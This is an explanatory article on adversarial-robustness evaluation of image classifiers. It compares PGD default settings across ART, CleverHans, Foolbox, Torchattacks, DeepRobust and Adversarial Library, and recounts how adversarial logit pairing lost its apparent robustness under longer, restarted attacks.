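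Release Alert's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists the flaw with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. Arawa's *CVE-2026-31229* (2026) recorded no known exploitation that month. Version 1.20.1 was still the newest release in June, so users had no repaired version to install and had to restrict the loading function themselves or keep untrusted files out of the pipeline. The flaw does not affect the calculation of robust accuracy, and a researcher who wraps a model already loaded in their own Python session does not run the vulnerable component.

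## One attack in six libraries: how default settings differ

The idea of a shared attack library is older than ART. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues argued for one in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016, retitled in a 2018 revision) because robustness is hard to measure without it. A model that stays accurate under attack may be robust, or its developers may have written a weak attack. If every laboratory writes its own attack, nobody can compare the results. They created CleverHans, a set of reference implementations for everyone to train and test with.

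That revision is itself an example of the problem, because its printed formula for FGSM omits the sign function. Anyone who implemented the attack from that formula would have got a different attack from the one in the library.

A reference implementation makes results easier to compare, but high accuracy measured with one doesn't show that a model is robust, although Papernot and colleagues wrote that researchers who used CleverHans could be assured it did. Two laboratories can run the same attack and both get accuracy figures that are far too high, for instance because both models mask their gradients. A fault in shared code also affects everyone who uses it.

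If a fix changes any benchmark result, the developers raise the first part of the version number, and they tell authors to compare results only when that part matches. They also ask authors to report the version, the attack and the value of every setting. Their sample sentence reports FGSM with an ε of 0.3 and an accuracy of 97.9%. Because FGSM is a one-step attack, this leaves out only the norm. PGD has many more settings, and the library uses its defaults for any that a researcher doesn't set.

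### The other libraries

Researchers can now choose from at least six implementations. Cinà and colleagues included ART, CleverHans, Foolbox, Torchattacks, DeepRobust and Adversarial Library in AttackBench and ran every attack at its default settings.

Foolbox is a large collection of attacks, including many that need only a model's decisions. Its developers rewrote version 3 from scratch so that one code base runs directly in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Foolbox Native*. As of June 2026, the last code upload was in early December 2025, according to OpenTrain, a site that rates research code.

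Torchattacks supports only PyTorch, and its PGD code is short enough to read in a few minutes. Neither its PGD pages nor CleverHans's README gives a date for recent work, so it is harder to judge how well either library is maintained.

DeepRobust, from Michigan State University, has a wider scope. Li, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *DeepRobust*, noted that existing libraries concentrated on attacks against image classifiers. They added defences, as well as attacks on graph data, where the attacker can alter the links between items instead of pixels. The project's focus has since shifted to graphs, and the last entry about images in the changelog of DSE-MSU's *DeepRobust* is from November 2021. The package tracker DepScope, on its *deeprobust* page, dates the last update to July 2024 and gives the project 5 out of 25 for maintenance.

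Adversarial Library gives researchers fast PyTorch implementations of recent attacks. It also has a function that runs an attack and counts the forward and backward passes. Version 0.2.8 came out in June 2026, according to PyPI's *Adversarial Library*, the latest release among the libraries with a known date. Its developer, Jérôme Rony, is also one of AttackBench's two lead authors.

Li and colleagues named one more library, AdverTorch, alongside CleverHans as the existing work in 2020. It is not among the six in AttackBench.

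### PGD defaults side by side

The table below compares the ℓ∞ version of PGD in each library. CleverHans has two rows because its TensorFlow and PyTorch versions differ. The older TensorFlow code, which contains a warning about a change due in April 2019, has a default for every setting. The PyTorch function has no defaults for ε, step size or number of iterations, judging by an adapted copy in IRT SystemX's *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.projected_gradient_descent*. DeepRobust has a preset for each dataset in a configuration file, and the user loads one by name, such as `PGD_CIFAR10`. For Adversarial Library, the number of runs and the loss come from SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.advlib_attacks.advlib_pgd*, a wrapper that calls the library's attack and may set its own defaults. "Unconfirmed" marks a setting that the published description of the attack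 doesn't specify.

| Library | Iterations | Step size (default ε) | Start | Runs | Loss | Label if the user gives none | Stops on success | Image returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 100 | 0.1 (0.3) | Original image | 1 | The one in the wrapper | Model's prediction | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| CleverHans, TensorFlow | 10 | 0.05 (0.3) | Random | 1 | Cross-entropy | Model's prediction | No | Last |
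| CleverHans, PyTorch (IRT SystemX copy) | No default | No default | Random | 1 | Unconfirmed | Model's prediction | No | Last |
| Foolbox | 40 | ε/30 (user sets ε) | Random | 1 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Torchattacks | 10 | 2/255 (8/255) | Random | 1 | Cross-entropy | User must give labels | No | Last |
| DeepRobust | Preset | Preset | Original image | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | User must give labels | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
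| Adversarial Library | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 1 | Cross-entropy | User must give labels | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The four implementations with known defaults each use a different combination of iterations and step size. The PyTorch version of CleverHans has no defaults, which is arguably the safest choice because researchers have to pick the values themselves and are then more likely to report them.

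### Starts, runs, losses and returned images

An attack that starts at the original image normally gives the same result every time, which makes code easier to check. But if the gradient there is zero or misleading, the attack has no other place to start. A random start avoids this problem without extra passes through the model, though the measured accuracy then varies a little from run to run.

ART controls the starting point and the number of runs with one setting, `num_random_init`. Zero means one run from the original image, and five means five runs from random points. CleverHans and Torchattacks have no setting for restarts, so the user has to write the loop and combine the results. Suppose each of five runs breaks 50 images out of 100, but 60 images break in at least one run. Robust accuracy is then 40%, but averaging the five runs would give 50%.

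The loss determines which gradient the attack follows. With cross-entropy, the gradient becomes very small when the model is confident. An ℓ∞ attack uses only the gradient's sign, so this does little harm until the values are so small that rounding errors affect the signs. A more common problem occurs when the model outputs probabilities. Adversarial Library expects raw scores, and the cross-entropy function in Torchattacks converts raw scores to probabilities itself. If the model has already converted them, the second conversion can make the gradient almost vanish for images the model classifies with high confidence. Clean accuracy doesn't change, because the highest-scoring class stays the same.

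The default label matters only for images that the model already gets wrong. The older CleverHans code has the same default as ART, so its attack can also accidentally make the model classify such an image correctly. Torchattacks always requires labels from the user, so the problem arises there only if the user passes the model's predictions as labels.

Stopping an attack once it succeeds saves computation and does not change robust accuracy at a fixed budget, provided that the attack returns the successful image. An attack that runs to the end and returns its last image can return one that the model classifies correctly, even though the model misclassified an earlier one. Cinà and colleagues note that many implementations return only the last image.

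### The reach test

A simple calculation shows whether an ℓ∞ attack can use its whole perturbation budget. Each iteration moves a pixel value by at most the step size α, so T iterations move it by at most Tα. To get from the original value to the edge of the budget, the attack needs

$$T\alpha \ge \varepsilon,$$

and to cross from one edge to the other it needs

$$T\alpha \ge 2\varepsilon.$$

With ε = 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel takes four iterations to move from its original value to the edge of the allowed range, and eight to move from one edge to the other. The longer distance matters because a random start may put a pixel close to the wrong edge, and because the gradient may change sign after the attack has pushed a pixel to one side.

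Here is the test for the four sets of defaults:

| Library | Tα as a multiple of ε | Iterations to reach the edge | Iterations to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 33.3 | 3 | 6 |
| CleverHans, TensorFlow | 1.67 | 6 | 12 |
| Foolbox | 1.33 | 30 | 60 |
| Torchattacks | 2.5 | 4 | 8 |

All four can reach the edge from the original image, but CleverHans and Foolbox cannot cross the whole range. Both use a random start by default. If a pixel's starting change is equally likely to be anywhere between −ε and ε, its distance from the edge that the attack wants is equally likely to be anything from zero to 2ε. Foolbox's 40 steps cover 1.33ε, so a third of the pixels cannot reach that edge even if the gradient never changes sign. For CleverHans the share is a sixth. (This ignores clipping to the valid range, which shortens the distance for very dark and very bright pixels.)

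Foolbox's values seem to come from work on handwritten digits. Its documentation gives the relative step size as 0.01/0.3, and Mądry and colleagues attacked their digit classifier with 40 iterations at a budget of 0.3. Foolbox applies the same ratio to every dataset. The seven-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used to train their CIFAR-10 network doesn't cross the range either, since seven steps of 2 total 14 and the range is 16 wide.

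An attack that fails the test may still be useful, since many images have adversarial examples well inside the budget. ART's defaults pass by a huge margin, mostly because the steps are so large, but passing doesn't guarantee that an attack is strong.

### Changing ε and leaving the step size alone

In ART, CleverHans's TensorFlow code and Torchattacks, the default step size is a fixed number. A user who changes ε for a different dataset but leaves the step size at its default can end up with a very different attack.

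If ε in ART is lowered from 0.3 to 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, the step stays at 0.1, or 25.5/255, which is more than three times the budget. The first iteration therefore overshoots, and projection pulls every pixel back to the edge of its allowed range, which gives the FGSM image. After that, whenever a pixel's gradient changes sign, the pixel jumps to the opposite edge, because the step is longer than the full width of the range. Apart from the effects of zero gradients and clipping to valid pixel values, the attack only visits the corners of the budget. It might find an adversarial example there, but it cannot reach any point in between, and 100 iterations may only jump back and forth between a few corners. Steps of 0.3 failed for a similar reason in the two-input example.

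The reach test cannot detect this fault, because Tα is now 319 times ε. A second rule is needed, that the step should be well below ε. CleverHans enforces a weak form of this rule by not allowing a step larger than ε, so its default step of 0.05 stops the code with an error when ε is 8/255.

The opposite mistake is easy to make in Torchattacks. If a user raises ε from 8/255 to 0.3 to test a digit classifier and changes nothing else, the ten steps of 2/255 can move each pixel by at most 0.078, about a quarter of ε. From a random start, only 13% of the pixels can reach the edge of the allowed range in the direction the attack pushes them. Most of the change to the image is then noise from the random start, which usually does far less damage than a directed change of the same size. The user would report robust accuracy at 0.3 after an attack that had searched only a small part of the allowed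 range.

The example in Torchattacks' own documentation uses a step of 1/255, smaller than the default, with the same ten iterations. Those steps can move a pixel by at most 10/255 in total, which is enough to get from the center of an 8/255 budget to its edge but not from one edge to the other.

Foolbox avoids both mistakes by defining the step relative to ε, unless the user supplies an absolute value. However, the distance the attack can travel still depends on the iteration count. A user who halves the iterations to 20 to save time also halves that distance, to 0.67ε, and the attack can no longer reach the edge from the original image.

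*WITCHcraft* (Goldstein, Ni and colleagues, 2019) describes iterative attacks without restarts as highly sensitive to the step size. It proposes drawing PGD's step size at random, as an alternative to many restarts that requires less computation. As far as their descriptions show, none of the libraries in the table does this in its standard PGD.

### Why ℓ2 versions differ more

In an ℓ∞ attack, every implementation can take the sign of the gradient and move each pixel by the same amount. An ℓ2 attack requires the programmer to make more decisions. Adversarial Library offers PGD only for ℓ∞, so those decisions don't arise there.

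The default budgets differ. Torchattacks uses an ε of 1.0 with ten steps of 0.2, while Croce and Hein used a budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. ART has the same defaults for every norm, so a user who changes only the norm from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 keeps a budget of 0.3. On a CIFAR-10 image, the ℓ∞ budget allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 16.6, about 55 times the ℓ2 budget.

Another decision is how to scale the gradient to length one when it is almost zero. Torchattacks adds 10⁻¹⁰ to the length before dividing by it, to avoid dividing by zero:

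$$\text{step} = \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2 + 10^{-10}}.$$

The added constant makes no difference for ordinary gradients, but it shortens the step when the gradient is extremely small. If the gradient's length is 10⁻¹⁰, the step is half as long as intended, and at 10⁻¹² it is about 1% of the intended length. Torchattacks averages the loss over the batch, so a larger batch makes the gradients smaller before this division. Batch size could therefore affect the result of an ℓ2 attack on an extremely confident model, which would not happen if the code divided by the exact length.

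The reach test is also less informative for ℓ2 attacks, because each step moves the whole image in one direction, and steps add up fully only if that direction stays the same. In the ℓ∞ case, each pixel moves separately, and steps with the same sign add up. Ten ℓ2 steps of 0.2 cover 2.0 in a straight line, but only 0.63 if each is at right angles to all the others. Foolbox's default of 50 steps of 0.025ε covers at most 1.25ε, and less if the path bends.

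Random starts differ most. A point drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius ε in n dimensions lies within a distance r of the centre with probability $(r/\varepsilon)^n$. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, half of such points lie beyond 0.9997ε, so a uniform draw almost always lands near the surface. Torchattacks instead draws a random direction and then a distance uniformly between 0 and ε. The average distance is therefore only ε/2, although a comment in the code describes the result as a uniformly random point.

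The IRT SystemX copy of CleverHans instead changes each pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε, as for an ℓ∞ attack, and then shrinks the change to fit the ℓ2 ball. For an image with 3,072 values, the change has a length of about 32ε before shrinking, so the attack's starting point is effectively always on the ball's surface.

A simplified calculation shows roughly how much the starting point matters. Suppose that the loss rises in one fixed direction, that the random start is at right angles to it, and that ε is 1 and the step 0.2. After four iterations, an attack that starts halfway to the surface of the ε-ball has moved 0.80 in the direction of rising loss. One that starts on the surface has moved only 0.65, because projection must first shrink the random part of the perturbation. After ten iterations the figures are 0.98 and 0.95. On such a simple loss, the starting point is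 nearly irrelevant in a longer attack, but in a short one it could affect the measured accuracy.

### What "PGD-20" has to specify

Papers often shorten an attack's description to its name and iteration count, such as "PGD-20". Suppose four researchers run 20 iterations of ℓ∞ PGD at ε = 8/255 and leave everything else at the default:

| Library | Step size | Distance covered | Start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
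| ART | 25.5/255 | 63.8ε | Original image | Visits only corners of the budget |
| CleverHans, TensorFlow | 12.75/255 | – | Random | Stops with an error |
| Foolbox | 0.27/255 | 0.67ε | Random | Two thirds of pixels cannot reach the edge they need |
| Torchattacks | 2/255 | 5ε | Random | Can cross the range twice |

Three of them could truthfully report a "PGD-20" result, and their figures would not be comparable.

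Defaults change between versions, so the library's name alone doesn't identify the settings. In older versions of Foolbox, described in Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, the corresponding ℓ∞ attack started from the original image, took ten steps of 0.05 and by default searched for the smallest ε that worked, using the user's ε only as a starting value. This made it closer to a minimum-norm attack than to ordinary PGD, and with the default of 20 search steps, "ten iterations" could mean about 200. Foolbox's developers also raised the default number of iterations for DDN, a minimum-norm attack, from 10 to 100.

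Cinà and colleagues point out that some attacks run restarts or tune their own settings internally, so one attack can make many more queries than another with the same iteration count.

A paper therefore has to give the library and its version, the norm, ε and the pixel scale, the number and size of the steps, the starting point and the number of runs. It also has to give the loss, the labels and the rule for counting an image as robust. Two sentences are enough: "We ran ℓ∞ PGD from Torchattacks [version] at ε = 8/255 on images scaled from 0 to 1, with 20 steps of 2/255 and cross-entropy loss on the true labels. We made five runs from uniformly random starting points and counted an image as robust only if the model classified it correctly before the attack and after every run."

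## Logit pairing: a defence that failed when the attack ran longer

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) defended networks for ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They reported 27.9% accuracy under multi-step white-box attacks, up from 1.5% for the best earlier defence. They stated their attack's budget, step size and number of steps, so readers could see how short it was. Later that year, two other groups ran PGD for longer on networks that used the method, and much of the apparent robustness disappeared.

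### Pairing and squeezing

Logits are the raw scores that a network converts into class probabilities. The loss in ordinary adversarial training never compares a network's logits for an image with those for its altered copy. Adversarial logit pairing adds that comparison. For a batch of m images $x_i$ with adversarial copies $\tilde{x}_i$, the training loss is

$$J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D\big(f(x_i),\, f(\tilde{x}_i)\big),$$

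where f gives the logits, D is an ℓ2 penalty on the difference between them, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. J is the classification loss, which Kannan and colleagues computed on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. They expected the penalty to steer the network towards meaningful features, such as the position of a cat's ears.

They also applied the penalty to random pairs of unaltered images, usually from different classes. They intended this version, clean logit pairing, as a control, but to their surprise it gave high accuracy under attack on two sets of digit images. They guessed that it worked by making the logits smaller, so they tested logit squeezing, which penalizes the size of the logits directly. Squeezing needs no adversarial examples during training and adds almost no computation. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, it reached 86.4% accuracy under 40-step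 PGD, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. The clean logit pairing result in particular needed a hard test, because there is no obvious reason why pulling the scores of a 3 and an 8 together should make a classifier robust.

### The attack behind the 27.9%

For ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues ran eight attacks with the CleverHans library and reported the lowest accuracy among them. All eight were targeted, either at a random class or at the class the network found least likely. Untargeted attacks on ImageNet can succeed by making the network mistake one breed of dog for a similar one. The lowest accuracy was 0.7% for an undefended network, 3.9% with adversarial training alone, and 27.9% with adversarial training and logit pairing.

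The attacks took at most ten steps and moved each pixel by at most 2/255 per step, and the largest budget was 16/255. At that budget, the allowed range is 32/255 wide and takes 16 steps to cross, but ten steps cover only 20/255. From a uniformly random start, three pixels in eight therefore cannot reach the edge the attack moves them toward.

Short attacks make sense during training because each extra step adds another backward pass for every image. Training took Kannan and colleagues about six days on some 50 graphics processors. A test goes through the images only once per attack, so each attack can run for many more steps.

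### From 20 steps to 1,000

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. They first took the evaluation code released with the network and raised the number of PGD steps from the default 20 to 100. Accuracy fell sharply, though they give no figure for the drop.

They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. At ε = 16/255, with a random target class for each image, the attack made the network predict the target class 98.6% of the time. The network classified 0.6% of the images correctly and put the remaining 0.8% in another wrong class. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

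The 27.9% and 0.6% figures come from different networks. Kannan and colleagues accepted the 0.6% result but replied that other, unreleased networks had produced their published figures. According to the re-evaluation's code page, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, the test images were ImageNet pictures of only 64 × 64 pixels. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) also points out that the released network's classification loss was computed on clean images alone, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended adding pairing to adversarial training. The re-evaluation therefore shows that the released network was not robust, and it makes the published 27.9% doubtful without directly refuting it.

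### Why the attack needed more steps

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images to find out what had slowed the attack. They varied each image in two directions, the sign of the gradient and a random pattern of pluses and minuses. The paired network's loss surface was sometimes bumpier than an undefended network's, with a lower loss close to the original image. On a bumpy surface, the gradient changes direction over short distances, so one attack step partly undoes another.

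A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that at each step, a pixel's gradient has the useful sign with probability p. Ignoring projection, the pixel moves in the useful direction by an average of (2p − 1)α per step, where α is the step size. Let α be 2 and the perturbation limit ε be 16, on the scale from 0 to 255. At this average rate, a pixel that starts at its original value reaches the limit in 8 steps if p is 1, 10 steps if p is 0.9, and 80 steps if p is 0.55. When p is 0.55, a 10-step attack therefore covers an eighth of the distance, while a 100-step attack reaches the limit.

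When Engstrom and colleagues traced the loss step by step, the attack took longer on the network trained with logit pairing than on the undefended one, but it still succeeded. They generally saw the same pattern across the images. At the full budget, both networks ended with roughly 0% accuracy. Pairing had made adversarial examples slower to find without removing them, which is a mild form of gradient masking. The threat model places no limit on computing time, so the delay does not count as robustness.

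Engstrom and colleagues also criticized the choice of training examples. Mądry and colleagues had trained on images altered to increase the loss for the true class as much as possible. Kannan and colleagues instead used targeted examples, which are altered to reduce the loss for one chosen wrong class. Training on these may leave the model open to other errors that are easier to cause.

### Step size, iterations and restarts on three datasets

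Mosbach and colleagues tested all three penalties by attacking 1,000 random test images from each dataset. They trained their own networks with clean pairing and squeezing because none were available. Like Kannan and colleagues, they used CleverHans, so a difference between libraries is unlikely to explain their results.

On MNIST the budget was 76.5 on a scale from 0 to 255, or 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures in the table are percentages, and "half" and "full" adversarial training mean that half or all of the training images were adversarial.

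| MNIST network | Clean accuracy | 40 steps of 2.55, one run | 200 steps of 50, one run | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 98.8 | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| Logit squeezing | 98.8 | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| Adversarial pairing, clean classification loss | 98.5 | 96.0 | 93.8 | 88.9 |
| Half adversarial training | 99.1 | 95.6 | 93.1 | 88.2 |
| Half adversarial training with pairing | 98.3 | 97.2 | 95.3 | 89.9 |
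| Full adversarial training | 98.9 | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| Full adversarial training with pairing | 98.4 | 96.6 | 93.8 | 85.7 |

Squeezing lost 31.6 points when the steps became larger and more numerous, and another 34.0 when the attack had 10,000 starting points. The table doesn't show how much of the first loss came from step size and how much from the number of iterations, because both changed at once. Mosbach and colleagues varied the two separately in a grid and found that larger and more numerous steps worked better than the usual 40 steps of 2.55. A step of 50 is about two thirds of the budget, which would normally be too coarse, but on a surface full of small peaks a long step can jump over them.

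Adversarial pairing remained far more robust than the penalties that need little computation, even when the classification loss used only clean images. This is less surprising given that the pairing term still uses adversarial images. It is much less clear whether pairing improves on adversarial training. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 88%, the standard error is about one percentage point, so most of the differences in the last column are too small to interpret. Adding pairing to full adversarial training appeared to raise accuracy by 1.4 points under the short attack, but under the strongest attack accuracy was 2.3 points lower than without pairing.

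For CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the budget was 16 on the same scale. That is twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10, which partly explains the low figures. The shortest attack, ten steps of size 2, matches the largest settings that Kannan and colleagues had used on ImageNet. The attacks were untargeted on CIFAR-10 and targeted random classes on Tiny ImageNet.

| Network | Clean accuracy | 10 steps of 2, one run | 400 steps of 4, one run | 400 steps of 4, 100 runs |
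|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Clean logit pairing | 73.9 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Logit squeezing | 81.7 | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| Adversarial pairing, clean classification loss | 71.5 | 23.6 | 11.7 | 10.7 |
| Half adversarial training | 73.8 | 18.6 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| Half adversarial training with pairing | 70.4 | 21.8 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| Full adversarial training | 65.7 | 16.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
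| Full adversarial training with pairing | 65.7 | 19.0 | 8.1 | 6.4 |
| **Tiny ImageNet** | | | | |
| Clean logit pairing | 48.5 | 12.2 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Logit squeezing | 49.4 | 12.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Released network with adversarial pairing | 72.0 | 31.8 | 10.0 | 3.6 |
| Half adversarial training | 46.3 | 25.1 | 13.5 | 9.4 |
| Half adversarial training with pairing | 45.2 | 26.3 | 18.7 | 13.5 |
| Full adversarial training | 41.2 | 25.5 | 19.5 | 16.3 |
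| Full adversarial training with pairing | 37.0 | 25.4 | 19.6 | 16.5 |

The short attack gave the wrong ranking on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, squeezing had the highest robust accuracy under ten steps but fell below every adversarially trained network under the strongest attack. The same happened on Tiny ImageNet to the network that Kannan and colleagues released. Its robust accuracy fell from 31.8% to 3.6%, which is better evidence than the comparison of 27.9% with 0.6% because the network, library and budget stayed the same. More and larger steps account for 21.8 points of that fall, and restarts for 6.4.

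A stronger attack doesn't always change which model looks more robust. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares two designs of image network under PGD, first averaging the attack's success rate over several runs and then using three random starts per image. The restarts raised the success rate on every dataset, but the same design still looked more fragile.

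Pairing raised the final accuracy of networks trained with half adversarial training by 3.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on Tiny ImageNet, but made almost no difference to those trained with full adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that it may provide some extra robustness, though much less than Kannan and colleagues had reported. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) later separated the effect of pairing from that of smaller logits and reported a better defence on CIFAR-10, again tested with PGD-based attacks.

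The adversarially trained Tiny ImageNet networks in the table were trained on targeted examples. Mosbach and colleagues also trained some on untargeted examples, and they say the results support the criticism by Engstrom and colleagues. The results for half adversarial training do support it, since final accuracy rose from 9.4% to 17.9%. With full adversarial training, however, final accuracy fell from 16.3% to 12.5% and clean accuracy dropped to 19.6%, so the choice between targeted and untargeted examples is less simple than the criticism suggests.

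### What restarts add

Running an attack for more steps helps if the loss is still rising. If the attack has reached a local maximum where the model still classifies the input correctly, more steps do little, and the attack needs to restart from a different point.

To see how rare a good starting point can be, Mosbach and colleagues ran PGD 10,000 times on single MNIST images and recorded the final loss of each run. They marked a loss of −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, above which the model must be wrong. Above that value, the true digit has a probability below 0.1, so the other nine digits share more than 0.9 and at least one of them must have more than 0.1. For some images, only a small fraction of the runs exceeded that loss. Their code page, *evaluating logit pairing methods*, describes a single run as standard practice and notes that it may miss such adversarial examples.

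If one run succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of r runs succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^r.$$

If each run independently succeeds with probability q = 0.001, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.1% with one run, 9.5% with 100 and more than 99.99% with 10,000. Ten thousand runs of 200 steps take two million gradient computations for each image that survives them all, compared with 40 for the usual attack.

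Mosbach and colleagues also tried SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs at many nearby points. One run of 200 iterations reduced the accuracy of the logit squeezing model on MNIST to 54.1%, below the 70.6% under short PGD but still far above the final 5.0%. SPSA also beat short PGD on the adversarially trained networks, so its success is as much evidence that the short attack was weak as that gradients were masked.

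Plots of the loss are also an unreliable test of robustness. For the MNIST network trained with adversarial pairing and a clean classification loss, the loss had a local peak at the original image, as one would expect from a masked gradient, but the network kept 88.9% accuracy against all 10,000 runs of the attack.

### Models on which longer attacks change little

For some adversarially trained networks, running the attack for more steps hardly lowers accuracy. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a network on downsampled ImageNet images before fine-tuning it on CIFAR-10. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 57.4% under 20 steps of PGD and 57.2% under 100, which suggests that further steps would have reduced it little, if at all.

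Marius Mosbach then ran the 100-step attack with 1,000 restarts on 1,000 of the test images, and accuracy was 52.9%. Some of the 4.3-point difference could come from the choice of images, since the standard error for 1,000 images is about 1.6 points. Hendrycks and colleagues note that 52.9% is still 7.1 points above the 45.8% of ordinary adversarial training. If anything, the gap would be larger under the same attack, because the 45.8% was measured with a weaker one.

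Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, varied step size and iterations independently, which makes it possible to separate their effects. They had trained a CIFAR-10 network with 500,000 extra images, and they attacked it at the same budget with five runs for each setting:

| Steps | Step size 0.005 | Step size 0.01 | Step size 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
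| 20 | 63.4% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| 40 | 62.8% | 62.5% | 63.0% |
| 60 | 62.6% | 62.5% | 62.8% |

Accuracy varies by 0.9 points across the whole table. Tripling the number of steps lowered accuracy by 0.8 points at the smallest step size and by 0.1 at the largest. A step of 0.02 is about two thirds of the budget, the same proportion that Mosbach and colleagues used on MNIST. Here, however, the middle step size was at least as effective at every number of steps, so the best step size depends on the model.

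Extra restarts barely lowered accuracy in this case. With 40 steps of size 0.01, accuracy was 62.7% after two runs, 62.4% after ten and 62.3% after twenty. Carmon and colleagues note that many more steps or restarts could lower it further, and cite the network of Hendrycks and colleagues as an example. When they attacked that network with the settings tuned on their own network (40 steps and five runs), accuracy was 57.7%, slightly higher than the 57.4% under a single run of 20 smaller steps. A moderate number of restarts had not revealed the drop that came with 1,000.

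### Why a flat curve does not prove robustness

If robust accuracy falls when an attack is given more steps or restarts, the shorter attack was too weak. Many papers plot accuracy against steps or restarts and treat a flat curve as evidence that the attack has found nearly all the adversarial examples, but it shows only that more of the same attack makes little difference.

In the two-input example from the first section, PGD with a step size of 0.3 would give a flat curve however many iterations it ran, although smaller steps succeed. A gradient of exactly zero would also give a flat curve.

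A restart curve can look flat when the starting points that lead to adversarial examples are rare. Suppose that for 5% of the test images, one random start in a thousand leads to an adversarial example. Twenty runs would lower accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, and 1,000 runs by 3.2. Averages over a test set can also hide images that take many iterations to attack. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that some images need thousands.

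Restarts also repeat any flaw in the attack's loss. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) describes a model on which PGD converged quickly and reached nearly the same final loss from different starts. An attack that targeted each wrong class in turn still fooled the model on some images where PGD had failed. In *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020), even 100 runs of 400 steps made several CIFAR-10 defences look much more robust than an attack with a different loss did.

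In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023) report the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a strong adversarially trained network under several attacks. Increasing PGD from 100 to 1,000 steps lowered accuracy by 0.05 points, from 53.92% to 53.87%, and running the 100-step attack with ten restarts left it at 53.92%. Combining six different 100-step attacks lowered it by about four points, to 49.80%.

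Papers still commonly treat a flat curve as evidence that gradients are not masked. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) does so because its results change little between 500 and 1,000 attack steps, and after 1,000 restarts. *MemLoss* (2025) draws the same conclusion from its own step and restart curves. Both papers also test their models with AutoAttack, which gives stronger evidence than either curve because it combines several attacks with different losses and search methods.

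## How many iterations are enough: a study of attacks that cycle

Long attacks take a lot of compute because every PGD iteration needs a forward pass and a backward pass. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, estimate that attacking an image for 20 to 100 steps takes as much compute as 40 to 200 ordinary predictions. By the same count, 1,000 steps take as much as 2,000 predictions. Yet guides to robustness testing have recommended 1,000 or more steps since 2018, and the failure of the logit pairing defense under longer attacks shows why.

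In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Philip Doldo, Derek Everett and colleagues found that much of the attack's computation is wasted. An ℓ∞ attack with a fixed step size often returns to a point it has already visited, then repeats the same steps until it reaches its iteration limit. Stopping the attack when it first revisits a point gives the same result.

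### Why PGD returns to the same point

In ℓ∞ PGD, every step moves a pixel value up or down by the same amount. If the step is ε/4 and the attack starts at the original image, a pixel value can differ from its original by only nine amounts, the multiples of ε/4 from −ε to ε. (Clipping to the valid range adds a few more.) A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the attack moves among 9³⁰⁷² points. An endless run must revisit one of them, but 9³⁰⁷² has over 2,900 digits, so the finite number of points alone doesn't explain why cycles appear within a thousand iterations.

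Cycles appear because many pixels get stuck at the edge of the perturbation budget. If the loss rises towards a point outside the budget, the attack keeps pushing most pixels outwards and projection keeps returning them to the edge. For another pixel, the loss may be highest at a change of 0.6ε. The attack steps from 0.5ε to 0.75ε, which is too far, and then back to 0.5ε. Once every pixel is either stuck or alternating, the whole image repeats every two iterations.

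In one example, Doldo and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the signs of successive gradients on the CIFAR-10 network of Carmon and colleagues. This lets us estimate how many pixel values alternate and how many stay at the edge of their allowed range. For lists of pluses and minuses, the similarity equals 1 − 2q, where q is the share of entries that differ. It settled near 0.7, so q was about 0.15, and roughly 460 of the 3,072 values were alternating. The other 85% received the same step every time and still didn't move, which can only happen at the edge.

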